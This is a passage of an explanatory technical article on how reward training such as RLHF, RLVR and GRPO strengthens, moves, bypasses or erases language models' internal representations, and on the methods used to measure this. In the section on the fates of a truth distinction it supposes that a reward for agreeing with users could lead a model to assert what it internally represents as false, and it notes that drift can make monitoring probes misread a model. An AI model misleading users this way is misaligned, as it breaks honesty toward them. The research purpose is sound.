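# How Reward-Driven Training Sharpens or Disrupts a Neural Network's Learned Representations

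## Representations, reward training, and what it means to sharpen or disrupt

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between its units, to improve its outputs according to a training signal. As it learns, it forms representations, which are patterns of internal activity that vary with properties of the input, such as the position of a ball on a screen or the language of a sentence. In reward-driven training, the signal is a score for the network's output rather than a correct output to copy. The method became well known through agents that learned to play video games from scratch, and it is now a standard late stage in training language models.

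A game-playing agent usually starts from random weights, so it has to learn its representations and its behaviour together during reward training. A language model already has representations from earlier training on text. Reward training may strengthen, rearrange or damage those representations, or leave them unchanged, and it is often impossible to tell which from the model's answers alone.

### Hidden layers, representations and directions

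A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It computes these probabilities using a stack of hidden layers, so called because their values appear in neither the input nor the output. At each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers called activations, which has several thousand entries in a large model. This vector is the input's representation at that layer, and it marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A different sentence gives a different point, and the same sentence also gives a different point after further training has changed the model's weights.

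A direction is a line in this space along which some concept varies. Truth makes a good example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with Meta's LLaMA-2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). They took the representation at the punctuation mark that closes the sentence, by which point the model has processed the whole claim. Then they averaged over the true statements, averaged over the false ones, and subtracted:

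θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The vector θ points from the false cluster towards the true one. For a new statement with representation h, the dot product θ · h gives its position along that direction. Statements above a cut-off between the two clusters are classified as true, and the rest as false. A simple classifier like this, which reads a concept from activations, is called a probe. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) summarizes the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that networks encode many concepts in roughly this way.

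"Truth" here means consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and suggests why a network trained only to predict text would encode truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so whether the last claim was true helps to predict the next. On this account, the network distinguishes true from false before any reward training. In the paper's simplified setting, a fraction ρ of passages is wholly true and the rest pair subjects with random attributes. A model that encodes which sort of passage it is processing lowers its prediction loss on the next attribute by the binary entropy of ρ, at least when the number of possible attributes is very large. This gain is greatest when ρ is one half.

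Representing a concept as a single line is a simplification, even for truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They also found that the representation occupies a plane, with a second direction for whether the sentence contains a "not". A single line is enough to explain the ideas, but the second direction can mislead anyone comparing a model before and after training.

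### The kinds of training

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) groups the stages that follow under the name "post-training". These stages differ in the training signal the model receives and in whose text it learns from.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of prompts with chosen answers. At each position in an answer, training raises the probability of the token that appears there. People or other models wrote the answers in advance, so the model does not learn from its own samples. Because SFT involves no reward, reward-based methods are usually compared with it.

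Policy-gradient reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores them, and raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected. Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the final score from each point in the answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token of a correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the weights are all zero and the prompt gives no reward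 signal. Both algorithms clip their updates to limit how far one batch can move a token's probability. Both are also on-policy, meaning that they learn from the current model's own samples, though Lambert notes that in practice the samples often come from a slightly older copy.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That network then scores the language model's samples, usually with one number for the whole answer. The score approximates human judgment but can be systematically wrong. A reward model that has learned to favor confident prose will give higher scores for confident wording, including in the sentence about Chicago.

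Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. The model again learns from its own samples, often by GRPO. The reward is hard to dispute but narrow, since a check on the final answer doesn't assess any of the steps that led to it.

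Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. Standard DPO doesn't sample answers during training. It uses a fixed dataset of pairs, many of which other models may have written, so it is off-policy. Some variants sample new pairs from the model as it trains. "Preference tuning" covers both RLHF and DPO.

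Most of these reward methods carry a leash. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a trained model π and its starting point π₀, it is the average, over answers y that π produces, of log π(y) − log π₀(y). Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times this quantity, where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Lambert derives:

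π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r, so an answer that the starting model could never produce stays at zero. DPO builds the same trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model into its loss. In many reasoning runs, developers have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model because they wanted the model to explore further and trusted a program's checks more than a reward model's scores.

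The KL penalty applies to the network's outputs. Two networks can assign identical probabilities to every answer with different hidden activity, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the representations are unchanged.

### Two meanings of sharpening

People use "sharpening" to mean either a change in a model's answers or a change in its hidden layers, and much of the disagreement about reward training comes from switching between the two meanings.

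Output sharpening means concentrating probability on fewer answers, mostly ones the model could already produce. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) defines it as a reweighting that makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The standard formula raises each complete answer's probability to a power α greater than one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that this can help because a correct answer may be more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all of them combined. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and seven other cities 0.10 each. It answers wrongly 70 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling raises Canberra to 56 percent, and using the fourth power raises it to 92 percent, without adding any new knowledge. The same operation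 does harm when the most probable answer is wrong. If Sydney starts at 0.40, Canberra at 0.20 and four other cities at 0.10 each, the fourth power lowers Canberra to 6 percent.

If the reward is the starting model's own log-probability for an answer, the formula for the KL-penalized optimum becomes π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is exactly output sharpening. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others instead multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, however unlikely that answer was at the start. In the Sydney case, with β at 0.5, Canberra rises from 20 percent to about 65, whereas sharpening would have made it even less likely. So in principle a task reward can make a correct answer overtake a more likely wrong one, which pure sharpening cannot do, provided the correct answer appears among the samples. How far this happens in practice is disputed.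 *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites analyses in which the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning resemble sharpening of what the base model already supports, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) has the subtitle *The Importance of Task Rewards*.

Everything above concerns the probabilities of answers. Feature sharpening is a change inside the network that makes a distinction stronger or easier to read out. A feature is a single interpretable component of a representation. Researchers usually look for many features at once with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into such components. For truth, feature sharpening would mean that the gap between the averages for true and false statements widens relative to the scatter of individual statements around those averages.

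Neither kind of sharpening implies the other. Doubling the scores that the last layer assigns to the possible next tokens, before they are converted to probabilities, sharpens the output distribution but leaves every hidden representation unchanged. Widening the gap between true and false statements in a middle layer changes no answers if the later layers don't use that gap.

A truth signal inside a network can also make its output more confident, as it does in the one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse. The layer retrieves the attribute it has stored for a subject and adds it, with opposite sign, to the attribute given in the text. The two largely cancel when they match, leaving a shorter vector than when they clash. A normalization step then divides by the vector's length, so after a true statement the components that favour the correct next attribute are larger and the model's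 next prediction is more peaked.

### Four fates of a distinction

Suppose a researcher uses a set of statements to fit a truth direction on a language model. A company then trains the model on a reward, and the researcher returns to it with the same statements.

Training may have strengthened the distinction, as in the feature sharpening just described. One would hope for this outcome from RLVR, because rewarding correct answers makes a clean truth signal useful to the later layers.

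The distinction between true and false may have moved to another direction. The network still separates the two, but anything external that relied on the old direction, such as a monitoring probe, now misreads the network. This kind of change is called "representational drift", a term borrowed from neuroscience. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) uses it for gradual change in neural responses to the same stimulus.

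The hidden layers may still separate true statements from false ones even though the model's answers no longer depend on that separation. A reward for agreeing with the user could have this effect. The model would still represent "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as false, but would tell a user who believes it that Chicago is in Canada.

Or training may have erased the distinction between true and false statements, so that both fall in the same region and no later layer can tell them apart. Training can erase many distinctions at once if it shrinks the representations into a few dimensions. A measure called effective rank detects this shrinkage.

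To tell these cases apart, a researcher can apply the old direction to the new activations, fit a new direction on the trained model, and intervene to test whether the model's answers depend on the distinction. One way to intervene is steering, which adds the direction to the activations. Another is to copy activations from one run to another, as Marks and Tegmark did to locate the truth signal. The researcher runs the model on the sentence about Chicago and again with "Toronto" in its place, copies activations from the true version into the false one, and measures how far the model's verdict shifts from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

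| Fate of the truth distinction | Old direction, new activations | Freshly fitted direction | Intervening on the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Separates true from false by a wider margin | Nearly the same line | Changes the answers |
| Moved | Separates poorly or not at all | Separates well, along another line | Changes the answers, along the new line |
| Bypassed | Separates about as well as before | Nearly the same line | Changes little or nothing |
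| Erased | Fails | Fails at every layer | Leaves nothing to act on |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A distinction can grow stronger in the middle layers while the last layers stop using it. Erasure is the hardest change to establish, because a linear probe also fails when the network still encodes the distinction but does so nonlinearly. A direction may also seem to have moved only because the test data differ. A direction fitted on plain statements will fail on a batch full of negations, even with no training in between.

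A truth representation can also appear to strengthen when it has not. On many lists of facts, the true statements are also the more likely text, so a direction fitted to them may track likelihood instead of truth. Output sharpening changes likelihoods, so it could make the truth signal along such a direction appear stronger. Marks and Tegmark guard against this by including sentences for which truth and likelihood differ. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

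A researcher needs to compare the trained model with the starting model before calling a distinction bypassed, because a gap between hidden state and answer may predate reward training. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a model's predictions sometimes disagree with its internal truth encoding. How often this happens is contested, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* answers the question in its full title with "Mostly Not". It also reports that the usual difference of averages, when computed on answers to questions, mainly captures whether a text is an answer at all, and separates correct answers from incorrect ones far less well. A researcher using such a direction could find the signal intact after training, see the model answer wrongly, and mistakenly report that the model had bypassed a distinction that the direction measures poorly.

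## How changes inside a network are measured

To compare a network before and after training, a researcher runs both versions on the same text and records the activations at a chosen layer. This gives two matrices, each with one row per token and one column per dimension. The researcher can then describe the overall distribution of the activations, track how a single concept is represented, or decompose the activations into thousands of features. The researcher then intervenes on the activations to test whether the model uses the structure these methods find.

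### Which text to run

A trained model writes different text, which complicates every comparison. Suppose each version answers the same questions and the researcher compares activations on the answers. Write f₀ and f₁ for the average activation of the network before and after training, and x₀ and x₁ for the text each version writes. The observed difference has two parts:

f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₀) = [f₀(x₁) − f₀(x₀)] + [f₁(x₁) − f₀(x₁)]

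The left bracket keeps the network constant and changes only the text. Only the right bracket measures representational drift.

The text a network reads during measurement can affect the result about as much as training does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how a base model and an instruction-tuned model represent their own uncertainty about the next token. The base model read text like its pretraining data, the tuned model read its own writing, and the two used nearly orthogonal subspaces. In a control experiment, the tuned model read conversations in one fixed format, with the assistant's turns written either by itself or by another model. Its subspaces for the two kinds of conversation were almost as orthogonal as those in the first comparison, although the network was the same.

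Researchers usually keep the text fixed so that any measured change must come from the model. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tokenized 256 held-out passages once and reused them at every measurement. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instead isolates the effect of the changed text by running answers from both the original and the trained model through the original model alone. Researchers also need to fix the text when they compare two prompts on one model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model generates a single response under a neutral prompt and then processes that response under each of the two prompts.

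However, fixed text such as web passages may miss some of the changes training causes if a model represents its own writing differently from other writing. Running both versions of the model on both texts covers all four combinations.

### The shape of the whole space

To describe the cloud of activations, a researcher subtracts the mean row from every row and computes the covariance matrix Σ = ZᵀZ/N, where Z is the centred matrix and N is its number of rows. Each eigenvector of Σ is an axis of the cloud, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along that axis. The eigenvalues are equal when the cloud is shaped like a ball, whereas a cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones.

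Effective rank condenses the eigenvalues into one number. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share of the variance, pᵢ, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In four dimensions with equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 and RankMe is 4.0. With shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.59 and RankMe is about 1.8. The second cloud still extends in all four dimensions, but its RankMe is lower because most of its variance lies along one of them.

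The name RankMe is used for two formulas, one based on eigenvalues and the other on singular values. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure for image networks and computed the shares from the singular values of the activation matrix. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes the shares more even. The uneven example above therefore scores about 3.1 instead of 1.8. The gap can be much larger on a real model. Wang measured a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 1,024 dimensions, before any further training. A single direction accounted for 99.5 percent of the variance, because language models produce a few extremely large activations. The eigenvalue formula gave 1.06 and the singular-value formula gave 120. Rescaling every token's vector to the same length raised these figures to 309 and 718.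 An effective rank near 1 may therefore result from the formula and the scaling rather than from rank collapse.

The eigenvalue decay rate, α, describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink from largest to smallest, assuming that the i-th eigenvalue, λᵢ, is proportional to i^(−α). The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when α is 1 and a hundredth when α is 2, so a larger α means that variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Researchers estimate α by plotting the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that the slope depends on which part of the curve is fitted. Many real curves are not straight, and some stay nearly flat before dropping sharply.

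Neither number directly measures how good a representation is. Effective rank counts directions that carry noise as well as those that carry useful distinctions. Garrido and colleagues found that a high rank was necessary for good performance in their image networks but did not guarantee it. They advised comparing only runs of the same training method. When Arputharaj and colleagues tested 260 vision models on six datasets, the singular-value version of RankMe correlated only mildly to moderately with the accuracy of a linear classifier, and the decay rate did not correlate significantly with it on most of the datasets.

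In language models, effective rank can rise when a model is damaged, although researchers often treat a falling rank as the warning sign. Wang tested this by damaging models on purpose. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on instruction data for 1,000 steps, with three random seeds per condition, and measured damage by the prediction loss on the 256 fixed passages. Healthy runs ended with a loss of 2.53. Runs that cycled through only eight training examples ended at 4.43, which is 75 percent higher, but their effective rank rose from 175 to 329 by the eigenvalue formula and from 813 to 878 by the singular-value formula on centred data. Variance had moved from the leading direction into the many small ones, which made the most damaged models appear to have the richest representations.

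A learning rate fifteen times too high also damaged the network, with a loss of 3.15, but the centred singular-value rank fell. In a separate set of runs with the same fault, the centred rank fell for all three seeds, while the uncentred rank rose for two of them. Whether the rank rose or fell therefore depended on the type of damage and on whether the researcher had subtracted the mean.

Wang then tried a more careful monitor, which tracked five statistics and raised an alarm when any of them moved too far in either direction. It detected every kind of damage within 60 steps, but the alarm came before a clear rise in held-out loss in only one of nine tests, and all three healthy runs set off false alarms. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on one small model, so they do not show how rank behaves under a reward. They are still reason enough to test performance separately before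 interpreting a rise or fall in rank as improvement or damage.

Effective rank also misses a cloud of activations that moves without changing shape, which principal-component shift is designed to detect. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, project the activations at each layer onto two principal components, average the positions over inputs and layers, and measure how far the average moves during training. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the average for Qwen3-14B-Base had moved by 8.5 on mathematical questions and 36.9 on tasks that need little reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning traces, it had moved by 19.2 and 38.2. The gap between the two methods is large on mathematical questions but small on the other tasks, so a single distance means little without knowing which inputs were used. The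 measure also ignores any movement outside the two components.

### Similarity between two models

Other measures compare the two activation matrices point by point. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, arrange them by how much rearrangement they permit. The strictest correlates each dimension in one model with the same dimension in the other. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis first looks for the rotation or reflection that best maps one cloud onto the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation and overall scale altogether, and asks whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. For centred matrices X and Y, its linear form is

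CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means identical geometry.

*PRISM* (2026) reports CKA above 0.998 at every layer between models before and after reinforcement learning, for three model families and three kinds of fixed text. This is good evidence that the overall layout survived, but only weak evidence about any particular concept, because large-variance directions dominate the CKA formula. In the earlier example of the uneven four-dimensional cloud, setting one of the small dimensions to zero for every input erases whatever that dimension encoded, yet CKA is still 0.998. *PRISM* also averaged the activations over each prompt, which can hide changes at individual tokens.

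Nearest-neighbour overlap is more sensitive to local changes than CKA. For each token, a researcher lists its k closest neighbours in each model, then divides the number of neighbours that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If two lists of ten share eight members, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Chan and colleagues found that RLVR left the global geometry largely intact but rearranged these neighbourhoods, so a study using only CKA would have missed part of the change.

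### Following a single concept

For a concept such as truth, a researcher can compute the difference-of-means direction θ separately at each checkpoint, using the same labelled statements, and take the cosine similarity:

cos(θ₀, θ₁) = θ₀ · θ₁ / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θ₁‖)

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not turned, and 0 means it has turned 90 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.5 is a strong resemblance. Small samples also lower the cosine below 1. One way to allow for this is to split the statements in half, fit a direction to each half at a single checkpoint, and use the cosine between the two directions as a baseline.

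The labels may correlate with something other than the intended concept. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the directions that separate reasoning tasks from memorization tasks in Qwen3-0.6B and in a publicly released version trained by GRPO. Both models process the same 400 examples in the same prompt template. But the reasoning and memorization tasks originally differed sharply in length, so a direction fitted to them could have encoded length. The researchers had to match the examples by length before interpreting any separation.

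Cosine similarity also fails to detect feature sharpening, because the gap between two groups can widen without changing direction. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) therefore record three properties of each concept: the mean direction of its examples, their angular spread around that direction, and the range of their vector lengths. Comparing these properties across checkpoints can reveal when a concept's examples cluster more tightly around the same mean direction. However, the method is fitted only to examples that have the concept. For visual concepts, the fitted regions contained about 94 percent of new examples but, in most networks tested, nearly as large a share of unrelated ones. A shift in such a region may therefore reflect a change across all examples rather than one specific to the concept.

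Probe transfer takes a probe trained on the original model's activations and applies it, unchanged, to the activations of the model after reward-driven training. Accuracy can be low even if the information is still present, because shifting all activations by the same amount can move both classes to the same side of the probe's cut-off.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which probes failed to transfer even though the information they detected remained. The probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus an offset) from one model's activations to the other's, using the same inputs and no concept labels. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift, so the space had also stretched or skewed. The distinction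 had moved, but a researcher who tested only transfer would have reported it as erased.

How much change a probe finds also depends on the token position where it is applied. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about a text's authorship before and after post-training. At the tokens of the text itself, probes trained before post-training still worked well afterward. At the position where the model forms its answer, the information had been reorganized, and in four of six model families even new probes trained after post-training read it less well on at least one set of texts.

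### Features found without labels

Probes require a researcher to choose the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of candidate concepts. It encodes an activation vector h as a long list of feature strengths z, almost all of them zero, and approximates h as Wz + b. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and together the columns form a dictionary.

Comparing an SAE trained on the model before reward training with one trained on it afterward does not reliably show which features are new, because SAEs learn different features even when the model is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds.

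The proportion of features that recur across training runs depends on the setup. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as matching if their cosine was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. At that rate, comparing two separately trained SAEs would make roughly a quarter of the features look new even if the model had not changed. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and had little effect on the model's predictions. Together they spanned much the same subspace in each run, but the SAEs divided it into features differently.

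One remedy is to use the same dictionary for all checkpoints. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pool activations from the base model and every reinforcement learning checkpoint, train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the pool, and freeze it. Each feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint, and its drift is its mean activation at the last checkpoint minus its mean activation at the first. In their mathematics runs, this method, called Fixed-SAE Track, mostly picked out formatting features. If training rotates a concept, the method can only show one feature weakening as others strengthen, because the directions are frozen. A feature that appears late and rarely may also contribute too little to the pool for the SAE to learn it.

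A crosscoder allows the direction to differ between models. It computes one shared set of feature strengths from both models' activations but has a separate dictionary for each model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare the lengths of a feature's two directions:

relative norm = ‖d(tuned)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖)

A value of 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 1 indicates a feature specific to the tuned model. Shi and colleagues also train a crosscoder jointly on a base model, its SFT version and its reinforcement learning version, so that they can compare all three within one set of features.

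A crosscoder can make features look specific to one model when both models have them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the standard training loss, which keeps features sparse by penalizing each feature's strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its directions. If a feature contributes only weakly to the base model, training may reduce the loss by shrinking its base direction to zero, even though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The feature then looks new although the base model has it. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, because the two together incur the same penalty as a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

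To find features wrongly labeled chat-only, researchers rescaled each chat-only feature to fit the base model's activations as closely as possible. A truly chat-specific feature should need a scale near zero. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this test. The BatchTopK variant largely avoids the problem by keeping only the strongest features in each batch, with no penalty on the lengths of the directions. Most of its chat-only features passed.

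Minder and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features affect the chat model's output. They added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norm closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the standard crosscoder, relative norm did not predict which features closed more of the gap. Shi and colleagues use a loss of the same form as the standard crosscoder's, so their counts of model-specific features may be inflated. Their experiments that switch features on and off do not depend on those counts.

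### Testing what the model uses

A probe can read information that later layers never use, such as the length of a question when length has no effect on the answer. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction being tested and α is the steering strength. If the model's answers change as predicted, the direction is sufficient to produce the effect, but this does not prove that the trained model produces the effect in the same way. A large enough push in almost any direction will also disturb the output, so Du and colleagues tried a range of strengths and compared their features with random directions. The effect peaked at a moderate strength for their features but not for random directions.

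Ablation instead removes the component of an activation h along a direction v. If v has length one, the new activation is h − (h · v)v. If performance drops, the model needed something in that component. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret, because the network may also store the information elsewhere.

Activation patching, the copying of activations between runs that Marks and Tegmark used, also works across two models, where it can test whether a particular internal change accounts for a gain in performance. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applies it to a model whose accuracy rose from 0.189 to 0.411 with reinforcement learning. The researchers first used the original model to find an eight-dimensional subspace at each layer that separates its thinking mode from its non-thinking mode. They then exchanged only that part of the activations:

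h(target) ← h(target) + QQᵀ(h(source) − h(target))

The columns of Q span the subspace, so QQᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies inside it. Patching from the original model into the trained one undoes the training's effect within the subspace, and patching the other way transfers it. The total gain is 0.222. If the first patch lowered accuracy to 0.300, it would have removed half of the gain, and the other half would have to depend on something outside those eight dimensions.

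A patched network is a hybrid that no training run produced, and *Represented but misread* notes that its behaviour can fall outside the range of its two source models. A share of the gain calculated by patching can therefore exceed 100 percent or be negative. Null results also need a control, because if the same intervention leaves the starting model's answers unchanged, it may have been too weak to have any effect.

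## How a reward signal reaches the hidden layers

A reward is one number for a whole answer, while a hidden state has thousands of entries. The reward affects hidden states through the probabilities of the sampled tokens, because training can act on a reward only by making those tokens more or less likely. At the last hidden layer, this effect is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### The push on the last hidden state

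A language model stores an output vector w for every token in its vocabulary. At each position it takes the dot product of every output vector with the last hidden state h. These scores, called logits, become probabilities once the model exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one:

p(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · h)

Policy-gradient training increases A · log p(y), where y is the sampled token and A is the advantage, the amount by which the answer scored better than expected. Differentiating with respect to h gives the direction in which a small training step would move the hidden state:

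push on h = A · (w_y − w̄), where w̄ = Σᵥ p(v) · w_v

A positive advantage moves h towards the output vector of the sampled token and away from w̄, the average output vector weighted by the model's current probabilities. A negative advantage moves it the other way.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with output vectors w_a = (1, 0, 0), w_b = (0, 1, 0) and w_c = (−1, 0, 0). The vector h starts at zero, so each token has a probability of 1/3 and w̄ = (0, 1/3, 0). The reward is 1 for token a and 0 for the others. The baseline is the expected reward, 1/3.

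| Sampled token | Advantage | w_y − w̄ | Push on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | (1, −1/3, 0) | (2/3, −2/9, 0) |
| b | −1/3 | (0, 2/3, 0) | (0, −2/9, 0) |
| c | −1/3 | (−1, −1/3, 0) | (1/3, 1/9, 0) |

Each token comes up a third of the time, so the expected push is (1/3, −1/9, 0). Moving h by that amount raises the probability of a from 33 to 46 percent and lowers b to 30 and c to 24. Tokens b and c received the same reward, but c's probability falls more because its output vector points directly away from a's.

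The reward does not push h along the third dimension, because no output vector has a component there and moving h that way would not change any probability. If that dimension encoded the language of the prompt, this reward would neither sharpen nor blur that encoding. In general, training on a reward does not directly change structure that is irrelevant to earning it.

In a real model this protection is only partial. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of output vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so almost every direction affects some token. But in most positions only a few tokens have appreciable probability, and nearly all of the expected push lies in the few dimensions that separate their output vectors.

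### From the last layer to the rest of the network

Training changes weights, and the hidden state moves as a result. Suppose the last layer computes h = Mu from an input vector u, and call the push g. A step of size η changes the matrix M by η · g · uᵀ. For any other text, with input vector u′, the hidden state then moves by

η · (u · u′) · g

A text that resembles the sampled one at this point in the network therefore moves in the same direction, even if the model never answered it during training. In the three-token example, the third row of M doesn't change, so the third entry of h doesn't change for any text. But an update to weights in lower layers passes through the nonlinear layers above them, so it may change the third entry of h for one prompt even if it leaves that entry unchanged for the sampled prompt. Reward training can thus damage a distinction that it never acted on directly.

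Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also weaken structure that the reward does not maintain. How much this matters depends on the length of training and the learning rate. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, ten thousand steps shrink a weight that the reward does not maintain by 0.1 percent. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the same number of steps would shrink it by about 10 percent.

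The example also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. The final layer's hidden state is used only for the prediction at its own position, but later positions can read the representations in the layers below. The gradient for one of those lower-layer representations is the sum of the gradients from its own position's prediction and from every later position that used it. A dimension that doesn't affect the next-token prediction can therefore still receive a gradient if it affects a calculation fifty tokens later.

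The model did not sample the prompt's tokens, so all of the training signal for the prompt arrives through attention. Suppose a user asks whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. A reward for the correct verdict can reach the truth signal at the end of that sentence only to the extent that changing the truth signal would change the verdict. If the later layers ignore the truth signal completely, the reward cannot directly strengthen it.

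This derivation applies to policy-gradient methods. Many game-playing agents learn to predict future reward instead, against targets that the network itself helps to compute.

### Only sampled answers teach

When the reward is 1 for a right token and 0 for a wrong one, the expected push simplifies to

p(1 − p) · (w̄(right) − w̄(wrong))

where p is the total probability of the right tokens and each w̄ is the average output vector within its group, weighted by probability. In the example, p(1 − p) is 2/9 and the difference of averages is (3/2, −1/2, 0), which again gives (1/3, −1/9, 0). The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time. It falls to about 0.01 when the model is right 1 percent of the time, and equally when it is right 99 percent of the time.

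Actual training uses only a few samples, so the signal is more uneven than this average suggests. Groups with uniform rewards give GRPO no signal, and they are common when success is rare. With eight answers per group and a success rate of 1 percent, about 92 percent of groups are entirely wrong. At a success rate of 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups are uniform. GRPO partly compensates for rarity when a correct answer does appear, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone correct answer among eight a weight of about +2.65.

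In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested what this means for a model's strategies. They invented an arithmetic task on scrambled symbols so that a small Qwen model could not rely on ordinary mathematics. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting value. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach one model to work forwards, another backwards, and a third to choose between the two at random. All three scored about 80 percent on short problems.

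The researchers then trained each model with GRPO on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only model at about 50, with essentially no gain on the type of problem that did not suit their strategy. The mixed model reached at least 95 percent on both types, mainly because it learned which strategy to use on which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any run, though the models carried out their existing strategies more accurately. The task is artificial and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the result does not prove that reinforcement learning cannot find new strategies. It is consistent with how the gradient is calculated, since solutions that the model never samples contribute nothing to it.

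### Rewarding and punishing

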